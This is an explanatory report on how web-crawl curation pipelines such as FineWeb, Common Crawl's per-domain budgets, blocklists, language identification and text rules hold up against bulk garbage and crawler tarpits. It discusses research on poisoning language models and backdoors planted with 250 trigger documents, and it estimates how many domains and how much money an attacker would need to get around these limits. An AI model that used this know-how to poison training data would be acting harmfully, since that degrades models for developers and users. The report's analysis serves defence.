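# Deduplication and quality filtering as defences against bulk garbage in web crawls

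## What garbage is put in front of crawlers, and what happens to a page before a model trains on it?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token in a text. A token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English word. This long first phase, called pretraining, uses trillions of tokens, mostly from the public web. Some companies run their own crawlers, programs that follow links and save what they find. Open projects mostly rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected web pages since 2007 and periodically releases snapshots of about two billion pages each.

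Anyone can put up a website and fill it with junk. Bulk garbage is worthless text that somebody publishes in large volume so that crawlers collect it and models trained on it get worse in general. A curation pipeline is a fixed sequence of steps that turns crawled pages into training text. Its builders mostly wanted to save computing time and raise benchmark scores, and they tuned it to handle ordinary web clutter such as menus, mirrors, adult sites and spam. Whether the same steps also stop deliberate garbage is a separate question.

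### One page's way into a training set

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, documented such a pipeline step by step. Their dataset, FineWeb, holds 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Take a museum's page with its opening hours. Common Crawl's crawler fetches the page and archives the raw HTML. A text extractor then pulls out the main text and discards menus, scripts and boilerplate. (Common Crawl also supplies a plain-text version of its pages, but that version keeps too much menu text, and models trained on it did worse.)

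Next, a blocklist removes pages at listed addresses; FineWeb uses one for adult sites. A small classifier estimates the probability that the text is English, and pages that score below 0.65 are dropped. Hand-written rules then filter pages by countable features, such as the number of words and the amount of repetition. After that, fuzzy deduplication looks for pages that share most of their short word sequences. FineWeb runs it separately within each snapshot, targets pages that are at least 75% similar, and keeps one random page from each cluster. Two more sets of rules complete FineWeb. For a smaller dataset, FineWeb-Edu, a learned classifier also scores each page for educational value, and a list of opening hours would probably score too low to be kept.

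| Step in FineWeb | Tokens left afterwards |
|---|---|
| Extraction, blocklist, language identification, first rules | about 36 trillion |
| Fuzzy deduplication within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Rules borrowed from C4, an older Google dataset (remove about 7%) | roughly 19 trillion, by calculation |
| Three further rules (remove about 22%) | 15 trillion |
| Educational quality classifier, for FineWeb-Edu only | 1.3 trillion |

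The heaviest losses probably come before the 36 trillion mark. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied several filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from a comparable pool, the 240 trillion tokens of text extracted from all of Common Crawl before 2023. On its own, the English filter left 28.2% of the sample, a repetition filter left 45.3%, and one that requires at least two occurrences of common words such as "the" and "of" left 50.4%. The rules of RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset from which FineWeb took part of its setup, combine these tests with others and left 13%. Adding deduplication and a quality classifier, as in the dataset DCLM-Baseline, left 2.1%.

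Much of the text removed before training is good. An English-language filter removes a well-written Portuguese page just as it removes a page of random letters, so a filter's overall removal rate is a poor guide to how much junk it catches.

The order of the steps varies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of online opposition to AI and the tools it uses, describes a typical pipeline as extraction, language identification, rule-based filtering, and then removal of near-duplicates. FineWeb puts deduplication between two sets of rules. C4 removes repeated three-line passages at the very end, and DCLM-Baseline adds a classifier that plain FineWeb lacks. The position of a test that looks at one page at a time affects the amount of computing needed but hardly anything else, because a page has to pass every test anyway. Position matters more for steps that compare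 or rewrite pages. A deduplicator can only match copies that earlier steps have left in, and C4's rules delete single lines, so later steps work on altered text.

Penedo and colleagues chose their steps by training pairs of models with 1.71 billion parameters that differed only in their data, then comparing average scores on eight benchmarks. They trained over 70 models in all. They kept filters that raised those scores on existing web data, which is a sensible test for building a dataset but doesn't measure resistance to an attacker.

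### What the attacker wants, and why the share counts

Most research on poisoned training data concerns an attacker with a precise aim, typically a backdoor that makes the model do what the attacker planned when a trigger phrase appears and behave normally otherwise. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents this takes. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that pair a trigger with random tokens. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and coherent text without it, but 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

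That number stayed the same although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it has little bearing on what the model learns to do after it. (The protection isn't total. In a related experiment, long further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.)

Someone who spreads bulk garbage has no trigger and no target. The aim is a model that is worse at everything, and here every clean page in the training set pulls the other way. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this case directly. They trained matched pairs of models, one clean and one with a share ε of corrupted tokens, and compared their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The relative rise, Δ, approximately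 followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Both the constant C and the exponent a grew with model size and drifted during training, so a figure from one model does not apply to another. The exponent determines how much damage a small share of garbage can do. In a smooth training problem it should be 2. A small garbage share ε moves the trained parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so a move of that size raises the loss only by an amount about proportional to ε². Reducing the garbage share to a tenth would then reduce the damage to about a hundredth.

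The trained models did not show that whole-number exponent. Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to heavy tails, meaning that much of what there is to learn is in rare, extreme examples. Suppose a learner caps the influence of any example at a level τ. Raising the cap reduces the error from losing rare clean signal, which shrinks as τ^(−β), but increases the error from poison, which grows as ε · τ^γ. Balancing the two leaves an error that scales as ε^(β/(β+γ)). The loss scales with the square of this error, so its exponent is 2β/(β+γ), which is always below 2. If γ were three times β, the exponent would be one half, and a tenth of the garbage would still do about a third of the damage. They prove their main results for a simplified regression problem and offer the extension to real language models as a hypothesis.

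Whatever the exponent, the damage vanishes as the share of garbage goes to zero, so harming a model trained on a large dataset takes an enormous volume of garbage. One percent of FineWeb is 150 billion tokens, or about 89 million pages at 1,680 tokens each, the average length of Souly and colleagues' documents, compared with 250 for a trigger. The number of pages crawlers must collect also depends on the survival rate (the share of documents entering a filter or pipeline that come out of it). If one garbage page in ten survives, crawlers have to collect about 890 million to leave 89 million in the finished dataset.

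Even then, the crudest garbage, random tokens, does surprisingly little harm. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, mixed random tokens into the training text of models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). Loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. They explain this by arguing that real text never starts like noise, so a model can learn the two separately, and what it learns about one barely affects the other. Noise from a narrow band of the vocabulary raised the loss less, but it lowered average accuracy on four text-classification tasks. With a simple linear classifier on top of the model, accuracy was 71.16% for the clean model, 71.26% for the one with 20% noise and 69.78% for the one with narrow-band noise.

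Mohri and colleagues added documents with shuffled words to a small pool of web text, in the extreme case eight times as much as the pool itself. A model of 15 million parameters did worse as a result. A model of 330 million, after enough passes over the data, did better with the shuffled documents than without them in every case except the extreme one. The shuffled documents were made from ordinary web pages outside the pool, and Mohri and colleagues suggest that words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together in them. The benefit depended on having scarce data and plenty of computing power, and with small training budgets the shuffled documents did harm. Mohri and colleagues also say that their finding does not cover false content that looks identical to good text.

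### Seven kinds of garbage

Crude garbage comes in a few recognisable forms, and the form determines which filter might catch it. The examples below all start from the same sentence, "The museum opens at nine and the café serves lunch until three."

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | One text at many addresses, unchanged | The sentence as it stands, on 10,000 pages |
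| Template pages | One text with some words swapped | "The library opens at ten and the kiosk serves lunch until four." |
| Random characters | Letter strings that form no words | "htqv bwo xkrmf pzue lnnd" |
| Shuffled real words | Real text with its word order destroyed | "three the lunch nine until museum serves at and café opens the" |
| Markov text | Words chosen by what followed the previous few words in a source text | "The museum opens at lunch until nine and the café opens at" |
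| Wrong language or script | Text outside the language the dataset is for | "Музей открывается в девять" |
| Keyword and link spam | Search terms and links without sentences | "museum tickets cheap museum hours café near me buy tickets" |

The kinds of garbage differ in how much of real language they keep. Copies and template pages keep all of it and can be recognised only by their number. Shuffled text keeps the right words at the right frequencies. Random characters keep nothing except, sometimes, plausible word lengths. Mohri and colleagues built theirs from invented words of three to eight letters, separated by spaces. Text in the wrong language may be excellent, and is garbage only because the builder of, say, an English dataset has no use for it. Keyword spam is the only kind that is already produced in quantity on the web for reasons other than harming language models.

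### How a program makes Markov text

Markov text needs a closer look because the best-known tools produce it. The generator first goes through a source text and lists, for every word, the words that follow it. Take a source of ten words:

*the dog saw the cat and the cat saw me*

"The" occurs three times, followed twice by "cat" and once by "dog". "Dog" is followed by "saw". "Saw" is followed once by "the" and once by "me". "Cat" is followed by "and" or "saw", and "and" by "the". To write, the program starts at some word and draws each next word at random from the list for the current one. It goes from "the" to "cat" with probability two thirds, and from "cat" to "saw" with probability one half. It can produce "the cat saw the dog saw me", which is meaningless even though every pair of neighbouring words in it appears in the source.

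A generator can also look back two words. In the source, "the cat" is followed by "and" or "saw", while every other pair is followed by only one word. The output therefore varies much less and stays closer to the original, as in "the dog saw the cat saw me". Looking back further makes the text smoother but copies more of the source verbatim. A large source text eases this trade-off because more pairs have several possible next words. Either way, the program only looks up a list of words and draws one, which takes very little computation compared with running a language model.

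### The tools in use

Much of the deliberately made garbage comes from website owners who are angry at crawlers. Zhang and colleagues examined 931,640 posts in 25 Reddit communities and identified 3,312 actions against AI, of which 151 concerned data poisoning and 64 concerned crawler tarpits. A tarpit serves a crawler an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to use up its time and bandwidth, and any harm to a model is secondary.

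Nepenthes, a crawler trap from January 2025, is the model for several later ones. Hackaday's *Trap Naughty Web Crawlers In Digestive Juices With Nepenthes* describes how it serves crawlers random pages full of further links, deliberately slowly, with Markov text as an option. According to 404 Media, its developer, who goes by Aaron B, says it can be used defensively, to flood a site with so many valid addresses that a crawler is unlikely to reach the real content, or offensively, by people who "just want to see these AI models burn".

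In *How to block and confuse AI crawlers with nepenthes and fail2ban*, Peter Molnar describes running a Nepenthes maze whose Markov generator he had trained on a single novel, James Joyce's *Ulysses*. He gave it up because it attracted hundreds of requests per second, more than his small server could handle.

Iocaine follows Nepenthes, but Nepenthes sits behind a link, while iocaine relies on the server in front of the site to send suspected AI crawlers to the garbage and everyone else to the real pages. The first release did not try to slow crawlers down and was, in its documentation's words, "purely about generating garbage". Later versions let the site owner decide how to treat each request, and they plant recognisable addresses in the maze so that a scraper can be identified if it returns disguised as an ordinary browser. The documentation of iocaine 3.5.1 puts reducing load on the site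 first among its aims, and ends with the appeal "Lets make AI poisoning the norm." Zhang and colleagues found that iocaine's pages consist of word strings, titles and links with no article body, which is unusual input for a text extractor.

Poison Fountain's main purpose is to damage models. Futurism reported in January 2026 that the project's website included the statement "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems"; Zhang and colleagues date the release to December 2025. Website owners forward crawler requests to a central service, which generates new text and code with deliberate errors for each request. The samples that Zhang and colleagues print include a fluent baseball report about a team that does not exist and valid code with two branches swapped. This output belongs to none of the seven kinds. It reads like ordinary documentation or news, so a filter would need factual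 knowledge to reject it.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare took nearly the opposite approach with AI Labyrinth. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes it as an optional feature for all customers, including those on free plans. When Cloudflare detects unauthorised crawling, it adds hidden links that lead to pages a language model wrote in advance. The stated aims are to waste the crawler's resources and to identify it, since hardly any human would follow four such links in a row. Cloudflare did not want to spread misinformation, so a model that trains on these pages gets bland but true text, made up of scientific facts unrelated to the site.

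In July 2026 Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?* described trials by a small group of publishers and online shops that also feed scrapers endless mazes or "statistically coherent nonsense". Simon Wistow, co-founder of Fastly, a content-delivery company that works with some of them, says this is meant to make scraping expensive for the many small operators who now do it almost for free. He admits that it also raises the site's own costs, because a simple bot left in a maze for five days might request 20 million pages. Frederick Jahn, co-founder of the company Centennal, thinks the method is too easy to spot and work around. He also says stealthy crawlers often never get the fake pages because they are not recognised as bots.

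## How much do crawl limits and domain blocklists keep out?

A crawler collects only part of the web, and the rules that determine which part also limit how much garbage gets into the archive. Nagel (2023), a Common Crawl engineer, reported in *Common Crawl* that an average monthly crawl held three billion pages, which linked to more than 25 billion different addresses. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the archive as a sample that generally contains a random selection of a site's pages.

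A second barrier is the blocklist, which developers use to drop pages by address when they build a dataset from the archive. Neither barrier depends on a page's text, so both treat random letters, Markov text and good prose alike.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

The crawler finds new addresses by sampling links from the previous crawl and entries from sitemaps, files that list a site's own pages. Just before each main crawl, it also spends about a day following links outward from the home pages of some 40 million hosts and domains. It obeys robots.txt, a file that site owners can use to bar crawlers from some or all of their pages.

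The number of pages a domain may contribute depends on its rank in the graph of links between domains. Common Crawl ranks domains by harmonic centrality, for which Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* give this formula:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u)

The sum runs over all other domains u, and d(v,u) is the number of links on the shortest path between v and u. A domain one link away from 100 others and two links away from another 1,000 scores 100 + 500 = 600.

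PageRank, the better-known measure, ranks a page higher when important pages link to it, so spammers can raise a page's rank by building many pages that link to one another. Harmonic centrality is harder to inflate this way because each domain adds at most 1 to another's score. A network of 10,000 interlinked spam domains therefore adds at most 10,000 to the score of any domain in it, while a domain four links away from 100 million others scores 25 million. One link from a well-connected site raises a new domain's score much more than a spam farm does. If the site is three links away from most of the web, the new domain is four links away and gets about three quarters of the site's score.

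Nagel listed the resulting budgets for 2022, which Common Crawl may have changed since. The top domains could each supply up to 35 million addresses, with at most 150,000 from one host. (A host is a full name such as blog.example.com, and the domain is the registered part, example.com.) A domain the crawler had never seen, or one ranked below 64 million, could supply up to 1,000 addresses, with at most 800 from one host and at most six subdomains.

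In a reply to Thrush (2022) in the forum thread *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, the same engineer explained how the crawler chooses which addresses to fetch within this limit. Each address starts with a score based on links. The score rises a little for every day since the last fetch, rises more if the address is new, and falls somewhat for stale links and past errors. The crawler sorts a domain's addresses by score and skips those beyond the limit.

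### What happens to an endless maze

Each Nepenthes page has about a dozen links back into the maze, according to heise online's *Nepenthes*, so a crawler without limits would never finish. Under the 2022 budget, Common Crawl's crawler would take at most 800 pages from such a maze on one unknown host. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains, so the maze would account for at most about one page in 2.7 million.

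This is due to the budget rather than the crawler's slow pace. The crawler waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, which would still allow 17,280 pages a day, or about 240,000 over a two-week crawl. Links found during a main crawl have to wait for the next one, which slows collection further. If a site owner disallows the maze in robots.txt to spare well-behaved crawlers, it stays out of Common Crawl altogether.

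Many unknown domains contribute no pages to a crawl. Common Crawl's link graph for June to August 2026 contains 119.7 million domains, more than three times the number that had pages in the August crawl.

The budget resets with each crawl, so a maze that stays online for a year can contribute twelve times. Common Crawl revisits unchanging pages less and less often (Common Crawl, 2026), but a service such as Poison Fountain, which generates new text for every request, would probably look like a constantly changing site and continue to be revisited as often as before. A few thousand pages a year are negligible as bulk garbage, but they would matter to an attacker trying to plant a backdoor, since the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed fit easily into one unknown domain's budget.

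None of this necessarily applies to companies that run their own crawlers. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) monitored 130 self-declared bots on 36 of their university's websites for 40 days. Compliance fell as the instructions became stricter, and some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt. The crawlers that sent hundreds of requests per second into Peter Molnar's maze clearly did not wait five seconds between requests. It is not known how many of those pages their operators stored, or whether they apply a budget afterwards.

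### Many domains instead of one

A crawl budget per domain does little against someone with many domains. In October 2017, Common Crawl's crawler ran into a cluster of link spam and fetched 56 million pages (1.5% of that crawl) from 70,000 domains. Links pointed to 320,000 domains in the cluster, with 2.5 billion subdomains. Nobody built the cluster to harm language models, but in one month it added more than half the number of pages needed to make up 1% of FineWeb, if they all survived the filters.

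Common Crawl responded by limiting subdomains and trying to detect the worst clusters. Nagel's test multiplies a domain's rank by its number of known subdomains, because an obscure domain with a huge number of them is suspicious. In a 2021 graph, the domain with the highest product ranked about 34 millionth and had nearly a million subdomains. Blogspot.com, a blogging platform, had over five million subdomains but ranked 24th, so its product was about 270,000 times smaller. Once the test has found part of a cluster, the rest is easy to find because its members link to one another.

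The test targets only the worst cases. Nagel writes in his slides that "spam is part of the web" and that some of it is acceptable in the data. Nagel later wrote in *how complete is CommonCrawl?*, a thread started by Portabella (2016), that Common Crawl also doesn't check sites for malicious content. It lacks the resources, and security researchers use the archive to study such sites.

### Blocklists and words in the address

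Developers who want cleaner data have to do their own blocking, and many start from the UT1 blocklist, which comes from a university in Toulouse. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes it as a set of thematic lists that schools usually use to control internet access. People and programs add to it two or three times a week, partly by exploring known addresses.

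*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) gives the size of each category in its domain blocklist. Adult sites make up 99% of the roughly 4.6 million entries. Another 42,000 are phishing and malware sites, and the rest are mostly dating, gambling and file-hosting sites. The authors included file-hosting sites because they tend to contain spam or unstructured text, but the list has only 909 of them, and no category covers meaningless text.

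They added a score based on words in the address, with three levels of severity. An address is rejected if it contains a word on the strict list, even inside a longer string, because some sites break up adult terms to escape detection. Words on the hard list count only as whole words, and words on the soft list, such as "webcam", count only if there are at least two. They scored addresses rather than page text because earlier word lists and classifiers had removed too much medical and legal writing and too much content from minorities.

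FineWeb and its multilingual successor, described in *FineWeb2* (2025), adopt this approach. Dolma 3, the training data for the open model Olmo 3, uses the word lists from both RefinedWeb and FineWeb. *FLUX* (2026) describes another pipeline and reports separate figures for the UT1 blocklist and for words in web addresses, measured on part of a 2025 snapshot.

| Pipeline | Filter | Share removed |
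|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | UT1 domains, before corrections | 0.73% of 832 million test pages |
| Dolma 3 | Banned words in addresses | 0.9% of documents |
| FLUX | UT1 domains | 0.26% of tokens |
| FLUX | Banned words in addresses | about 0.08% of tokens |

These shares are tiny next to what later filters remove. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the hand-written filters together removed 76% of Dolma 3's pool of 252.6 billion documents. Address filters may still be worth running, since they took only 1.7% of that pipeline's processing time.

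Domain blocklists are almost useless against a new source of garbage. FLUX rejects a page only if its registered domain exactly matches one on the list, so a domain registered last week passes. A ten-year-old personal blog whose owner has just installed iocaine also passes, and that owner has no reason to put adult terms in the page addresses. Of the seven kinds of garbage, keyword and link spam is the most likely to be on a list already, because people were blocking it long before language models existed.

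Blocklists have one advantage over crawl limits because they work retroactively. A developer can apply today's list to a snapshot from 2019. An attacker who keeps changing domains therefore protects the old pages only until somebody lists the old domains, and every new domain starts with the smallest page budget.

Filling 1% of FineWeb would take 890 million crawled pages if one in ten survived. At 1,000 pages per domain, that means 890,000 domains in a single crawl, or about 74,000 if each supplies 1,000 fresh pages to each of twelve consecutive crawls. At an assumed $2 per name, registration would cost $1.8 million or $150,000 respectively, before hosting. The spammers of 2017 had 320,000 domains, so these numbers aren't out of reach. Getting the crawler to visit is probably harder, because it needs links from pages Common Crawl already knows about. If the attacker's own domains provide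 those links, the domains form the kind of cluster that Common Crawl looks for.

### Pravda, RRN and Glassbridge in the archive

In April 2026 the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, published *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of how much state propaganda had got into Common Crawl. Propaganda sites publish readable articles with a political aim rather than bulk garbage, but they have to pass the same crawl limits and blocklists. The audit found that the archive held 37 articles from the English-language site of Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network, in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

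DFRLab attributes this partly to the site's robots.txt and sitemap, which give crawlers a directory of its pages, and partly to the crawler assigning the domain a higher value. The second explanation fits the crawl limits, since 40,000 pages spread evenly over twelve crawls would be about 3,300 per crawl, several times the 2022 limit for an unknown domain. The site's sitemap grew much faster than the archived part, so the limits still kept most of the site out. And 40,000 pages are very few for Common Crawl, which collected 2.29 billion in November 2025 alone.

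DFRLab also tested whether archived propaganda had reached a model. It gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has a knowledge cut-off of December 2023, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued it word for word. Most Pravda pages are too recent for this test. The model reproduced almost verbatim a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. It did not reproduce pages from "Reliable Russian News" (RRN), part of a Russian operation called Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of them during 2023.

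DFRLab concludes from the RRN result that being in Common Crawl does not guarantee being in the training data. This is true, and DFRLab notes that Meta does its own deduplication, filtering and quality scoring, but the failed test is weak evidence for it. Meta may have filtered the pages out or never used the snapshots that contained them. The model may also have trained on them once or twice without memorising them, since models mostly reproduce text that appeared many times in their training data. Deduplication would make memorisation less likely by reducing 17 copies of an article to one. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how often the model reproduces pages that were certainly in its training data and appeared there equally few times.

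Testing whether a model can reproduce a site's text is even less informative for real bulk garbage. Training on Markov text can make a model worse even if the model can't reproduce it, and a generator that never writes the same page twice gives the model no repeated pages to memorise. With an open dataset such as FineWeb, researchers can instead search the finished dataset for URLs from a given domain.

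The third operation, Glassbridge, is a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media content under other names. Its articles appear only after a browser has run the page's JavaScript. Common Crawl's crawler saves the raw HTML and runs no scripts, so the archived pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text. The same sites also carried press releases in plain HTML, and the model reproduced one almost verbatim. The JavaScript barrier was accidental, and it doesn't keep out pages from Nepenthes or iocaine, which generate them on the server.

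### Stricter limits and their price

A developer who wants more protection can cap the number of pages per domain in the finished dataset. Trafilatura, the program that extracts text for FineWeb, can sample URLs by domain, and its documentation page *URL management* recommends doing so to keep a few sites from dominating a collection. A cap would have held back Pravda's 40,000 pages. It also forces an attacker to use more domains. With a cap of 100 pages per domain, an attacker would need 890,000 domains to supply 1% of FineWeb, even if every page survived the filters. The cap should count tokens as well as pages, because Common Crawl keeps up to 5 MiB of each page.

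A cap on pages per domain would remove little from small independent sites, since the average domain in the August 2026 crawl had only about 65 pages. The loss would be much greater for small sites on shared platforms. Common Crawl counts all of Blogspot as one domain, for example, so a cap of 1,000 pages would include at most one in five thousand of its blogs. A cap per host would spare the blogs, but an attacker could get around it by creating free subdomains.

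Developers could also filter by domain age, using the link graphs Common Crawl has published regularly since 2017 to drop domains that first appeared less than a year before the crawl. This would stop freshly registered domains and make it pointless to switch quickly to new ones, but it would also remove every new small-business site, local news site and personal page. It wouldn't have stopped Pravda for long, because the English site dates from 2023 and most of its archived pages came after November 2024. It also wouldn't help against garbage on old domains, including expired ones that someone has bought.

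Developers could also score each domain by its provenance, such as its rank in the link graph. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) shows how blunt a rule about whole sites can be. To respect copyright opt-outs, its authors dropped every page from sites that barred Common Crawl's crawler or had no robots.txt file. The first condition probably also removes some sites that feed garbage to crawlers, but the second removes sites regardless of the quality of their writing.

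A minimum rank would have a similar effect on anyone with few incoming links, such as hobbyists, small associations and speakers of small languages. It is unclear who would lose most. Stranisci and Hardmeier point out in *What Are They Filtering Out?* that research on filters that remove harmful content has barely examined their effect on vulnerable groups.

Even a blocklist that people have checked can wrongly exclude many pages when applied to a large crawl. RefinedWeb tested UT1 on 832 million pages and found that fewer than 100 wrongly listed domains, including blogging platforms and pop culture news sites, accounted for a significant part of what it removed. These errors were found by inspecting every entry that matched more than 4,000 pages, a method that would miss a wrongly blocked site with 65 pages.

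## Which garbage do language identification and simple text rules catch?

After blocklists check a page's address, a typical pipeline applies language identification and hand-written rules to its text. Both take little enough compute to run on billions of pages, but they check only surface features, not whether the sentences mean anything.

### How fastText recognises a language

Most open pipelines identify languages with fastText, a text classifier from Facebook's AI research group. Its standard language identification model covers 176 languages. The model cuts each word into short overlapping strings of characters, called character n-grams. For example, if each string has three characters and a hyphen marks the edge of a word, "the" becomes "-th", "the" and "he-". Training gives each string a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the languages in which the string tends to occur.

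To classify a page, fastText averages the vectors of all its strings into one vector, h. A linear layer turns h into a score for each language, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(w_k · h) / Σ exp(w_j · h)

Here w_k stands for the weights learned for language k, and the sum runs over every language j the classifier covers. If a classifier covers only English, German and Dutch and gives the museum sentence scores of 4, 2 and 1, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probability of English is 54.6 / 64.7, or 84%.

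*Olmo 3* gives a threshold of 0.65 for Dolma 3, the same as FineWeb's. C4's threshold is much stricter, at 0.99, but C4 uses a different program, langdetect. *FineWeb2* lists thresholds of 0.7 for mC4, the multilingual version of C4, and 0.5 for CC-100.

Random characters usually fail this test. Strings such as "xkr" and "krm" occur in hardly any English word, so their average doesn't point towards English. If the three-language classifier gave "htqv bwo xkrmf" scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of English would be only 39%. But the probabilities have to add up to 100% even for pure noise, so occasionally one language gets most of the total and the noise can pass.

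Shuffled real words pass language identification because the score is an average over strings that end at the edges of words, so reordering whole words doesn't change it. Markov text also passes, because it consists of real words at roughly their usual frequencies. Zhang and colleagues found a page from a Nepenthes maze in the released FineWeb dataset, and FineWeb's classifier had given it a 0.985 probability of being English.

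### Why junk collects in small languages

An English dataset simply loses the pages that its classifier rejects. A multilingual dataset sorts them into other languages, and if a language is rare, even a tiny error rate can fill its part of the dataset with noise. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, gave a formula for the share of accepted pages that really are in the language:

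precision = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

In this formula, x is the language's share of the web, r is the share of its pages that the classifier recognises, and f is the share of all other pages that it wrongly accepts. Their example has 100 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in the small language. The classifier recognises 99% of those and wrongly accepts 0.01% of the rest. The table compares this with English at the same error rates. English makes up about 40% of Common Crawl's documents when counted with FineWeb's threshold.

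| | English | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the language | 40 billion | 10,000 |
| Pages rightly accepted | 39.6 billion | 9,900 |
| Pages wrongly accepted | 6 million | 10 million |
| Share of accepted pages in the right language | 99.98% | just under 0.1% |

For even half of the small language's pages to be genuine, the classifier could wrongly accept only about one page in ten million.

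Caswell and colleagues at Google ran into this problem when they tried to collect text in a thousand languages. Their largest classifier covered 1,629 languages and had a median F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 97.9% on clean test data. But when people checked the text it had found on the web for many of the smaller languages, only about 5% was in the right language.

The type of junk differed by language. The Aymara collection was mostly text in old fonts that came out as nearly random strings like "Orilyzewuhubys ukagupixog". Half of the Oromo collection was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because "ess", "essa" and "sa" are among the most common strings in Oromo. Repeating one string, as in "MEEEEEE", could also make the classifier assign a text to the wrong language. Caswell and colleagues raised median precision from 5.5% to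 71.2% by using lists of typical words for each language and a larger classifier.

Many published datasets had the same problem. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had volunteers check up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. Fifteen samples contained no correct sentences. With every language counted equally, 16.0% of the sampled mC4 text was in the wrong language and 11.4% was not language. Weighted by collection size, the figures fall to 2.3% and 5.0%. The study concentrated on the smallest collections, so the equal-weight figures probably overstate the problem across all of mC4's languages.

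Newer pipelines have improved on this. *FineWeb2* replaced the 176-language classifier with GlotLID, which knows 1,880 languages and has separate labels for common types of noise and for unsupported scripts. Noise no longer has to end up in a real language. The probability threshold also varies by language:

threshold = median − one standard deviation, but at least 0.3 and at most 0.9

The median and standard deviation are calculated from the classifier's scores for each language. Thresholds above 0.8 work best for Russian and Arabic. For Swahili, the best threshold is around 0.3, which still removes almost 65% of the pages labelled Swahili.

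FineWeb2 then checked for words that are common in one language and rare in others, and removed documents that contained none of them. In roughly a third of about 1,900 languages, these made up more than 10% of the documents. Because some word lists were too strict, it kept such pages if their address included the language's name or code. A manual check of three small languages found that precision had risen by almost 30% for some of them. The remaining text is often narrow, since in 70% of the collections more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

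Deliberate garbage could still do more harm in languages with little web text than in English, because less of it is needed. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and only 474 of them have more than 1,000 documents. An unknown domain could supply 1,000 pages per crawl in 2022. At that rate, a single domain could outweigh all the genuine text in many of these languages if its pages passed the filters. The model as a whole would barely change, because such languages make up a tiny part of its training text, but people who use it in one of them would be much worse off.

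### The rules of C4, Gopher and FineWeb

Most rule-based filters today derive from two sets of rules. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced the rules for C4, and *Scaling Language Models* (2021) introduced those for Gopher, a DeepMind language model. FineWeb uses the Gopher rules with their original thresholds, most of the C4 rules, and three of its own.

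| Feature | C4 | Gopher | Added by FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Page has at least 5 sentences, line at least 3 words | Page has 50 to 100,000 words | |
| Average word length | | 3 to 10 characters | |
| Symbols | No curly brackets on the page | At most one hash sign, and at most one ellipsis, per 10 words | |
| Letters | | At least 80% of words contain a letter | |
| Stop words | | At least two of *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* | |
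| Line endings | Every line without terminal punctuation is deleted | At most 30% of lines end in an ellipsis | More than 12% of lines end in punctuation |
| Line form | | At most 90% of lines start with a bullet point | Fewer than 67% of lines are under 30 characters |
| Repeated lines | | At most 30% of lines and 20% of characters | Under 10% of characters |
| Repeated phrases | | Most frequent word pair fills at most 20% of characters, repeated ten-word phrases at most 10% | |

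Terminal punctuation means a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. A line is the text between two line breaks, so on many pages it is a whole paragraph. C4 also deletes lines that mention Javascript and drops pages that contain the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a word from a list of obscenities. RefinedWeb added rules for single lines, such as deleting lines that contain only one word, only digits, or only a counter like "3 likes".

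Stop words are very common words that hold sentences together. Almost any English paragraph contains at least two of the eight on Gopher's list, while a list of product names may contain none. The Gopher team included this rule to remove pages that pass as English but contain no coherent English text. They removed repetitive text partly because it may contribute to language models' tendency to repeat themselves.

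The repetition limits can affect ordinary pages. Suppose a page has ten lines of equal length, and three of them are the same cookie notice. If every appearance after the first counts as a duplicate, duplicates make up 20% of the characters, which is just within Gopher's limit but twice FineWeb's.

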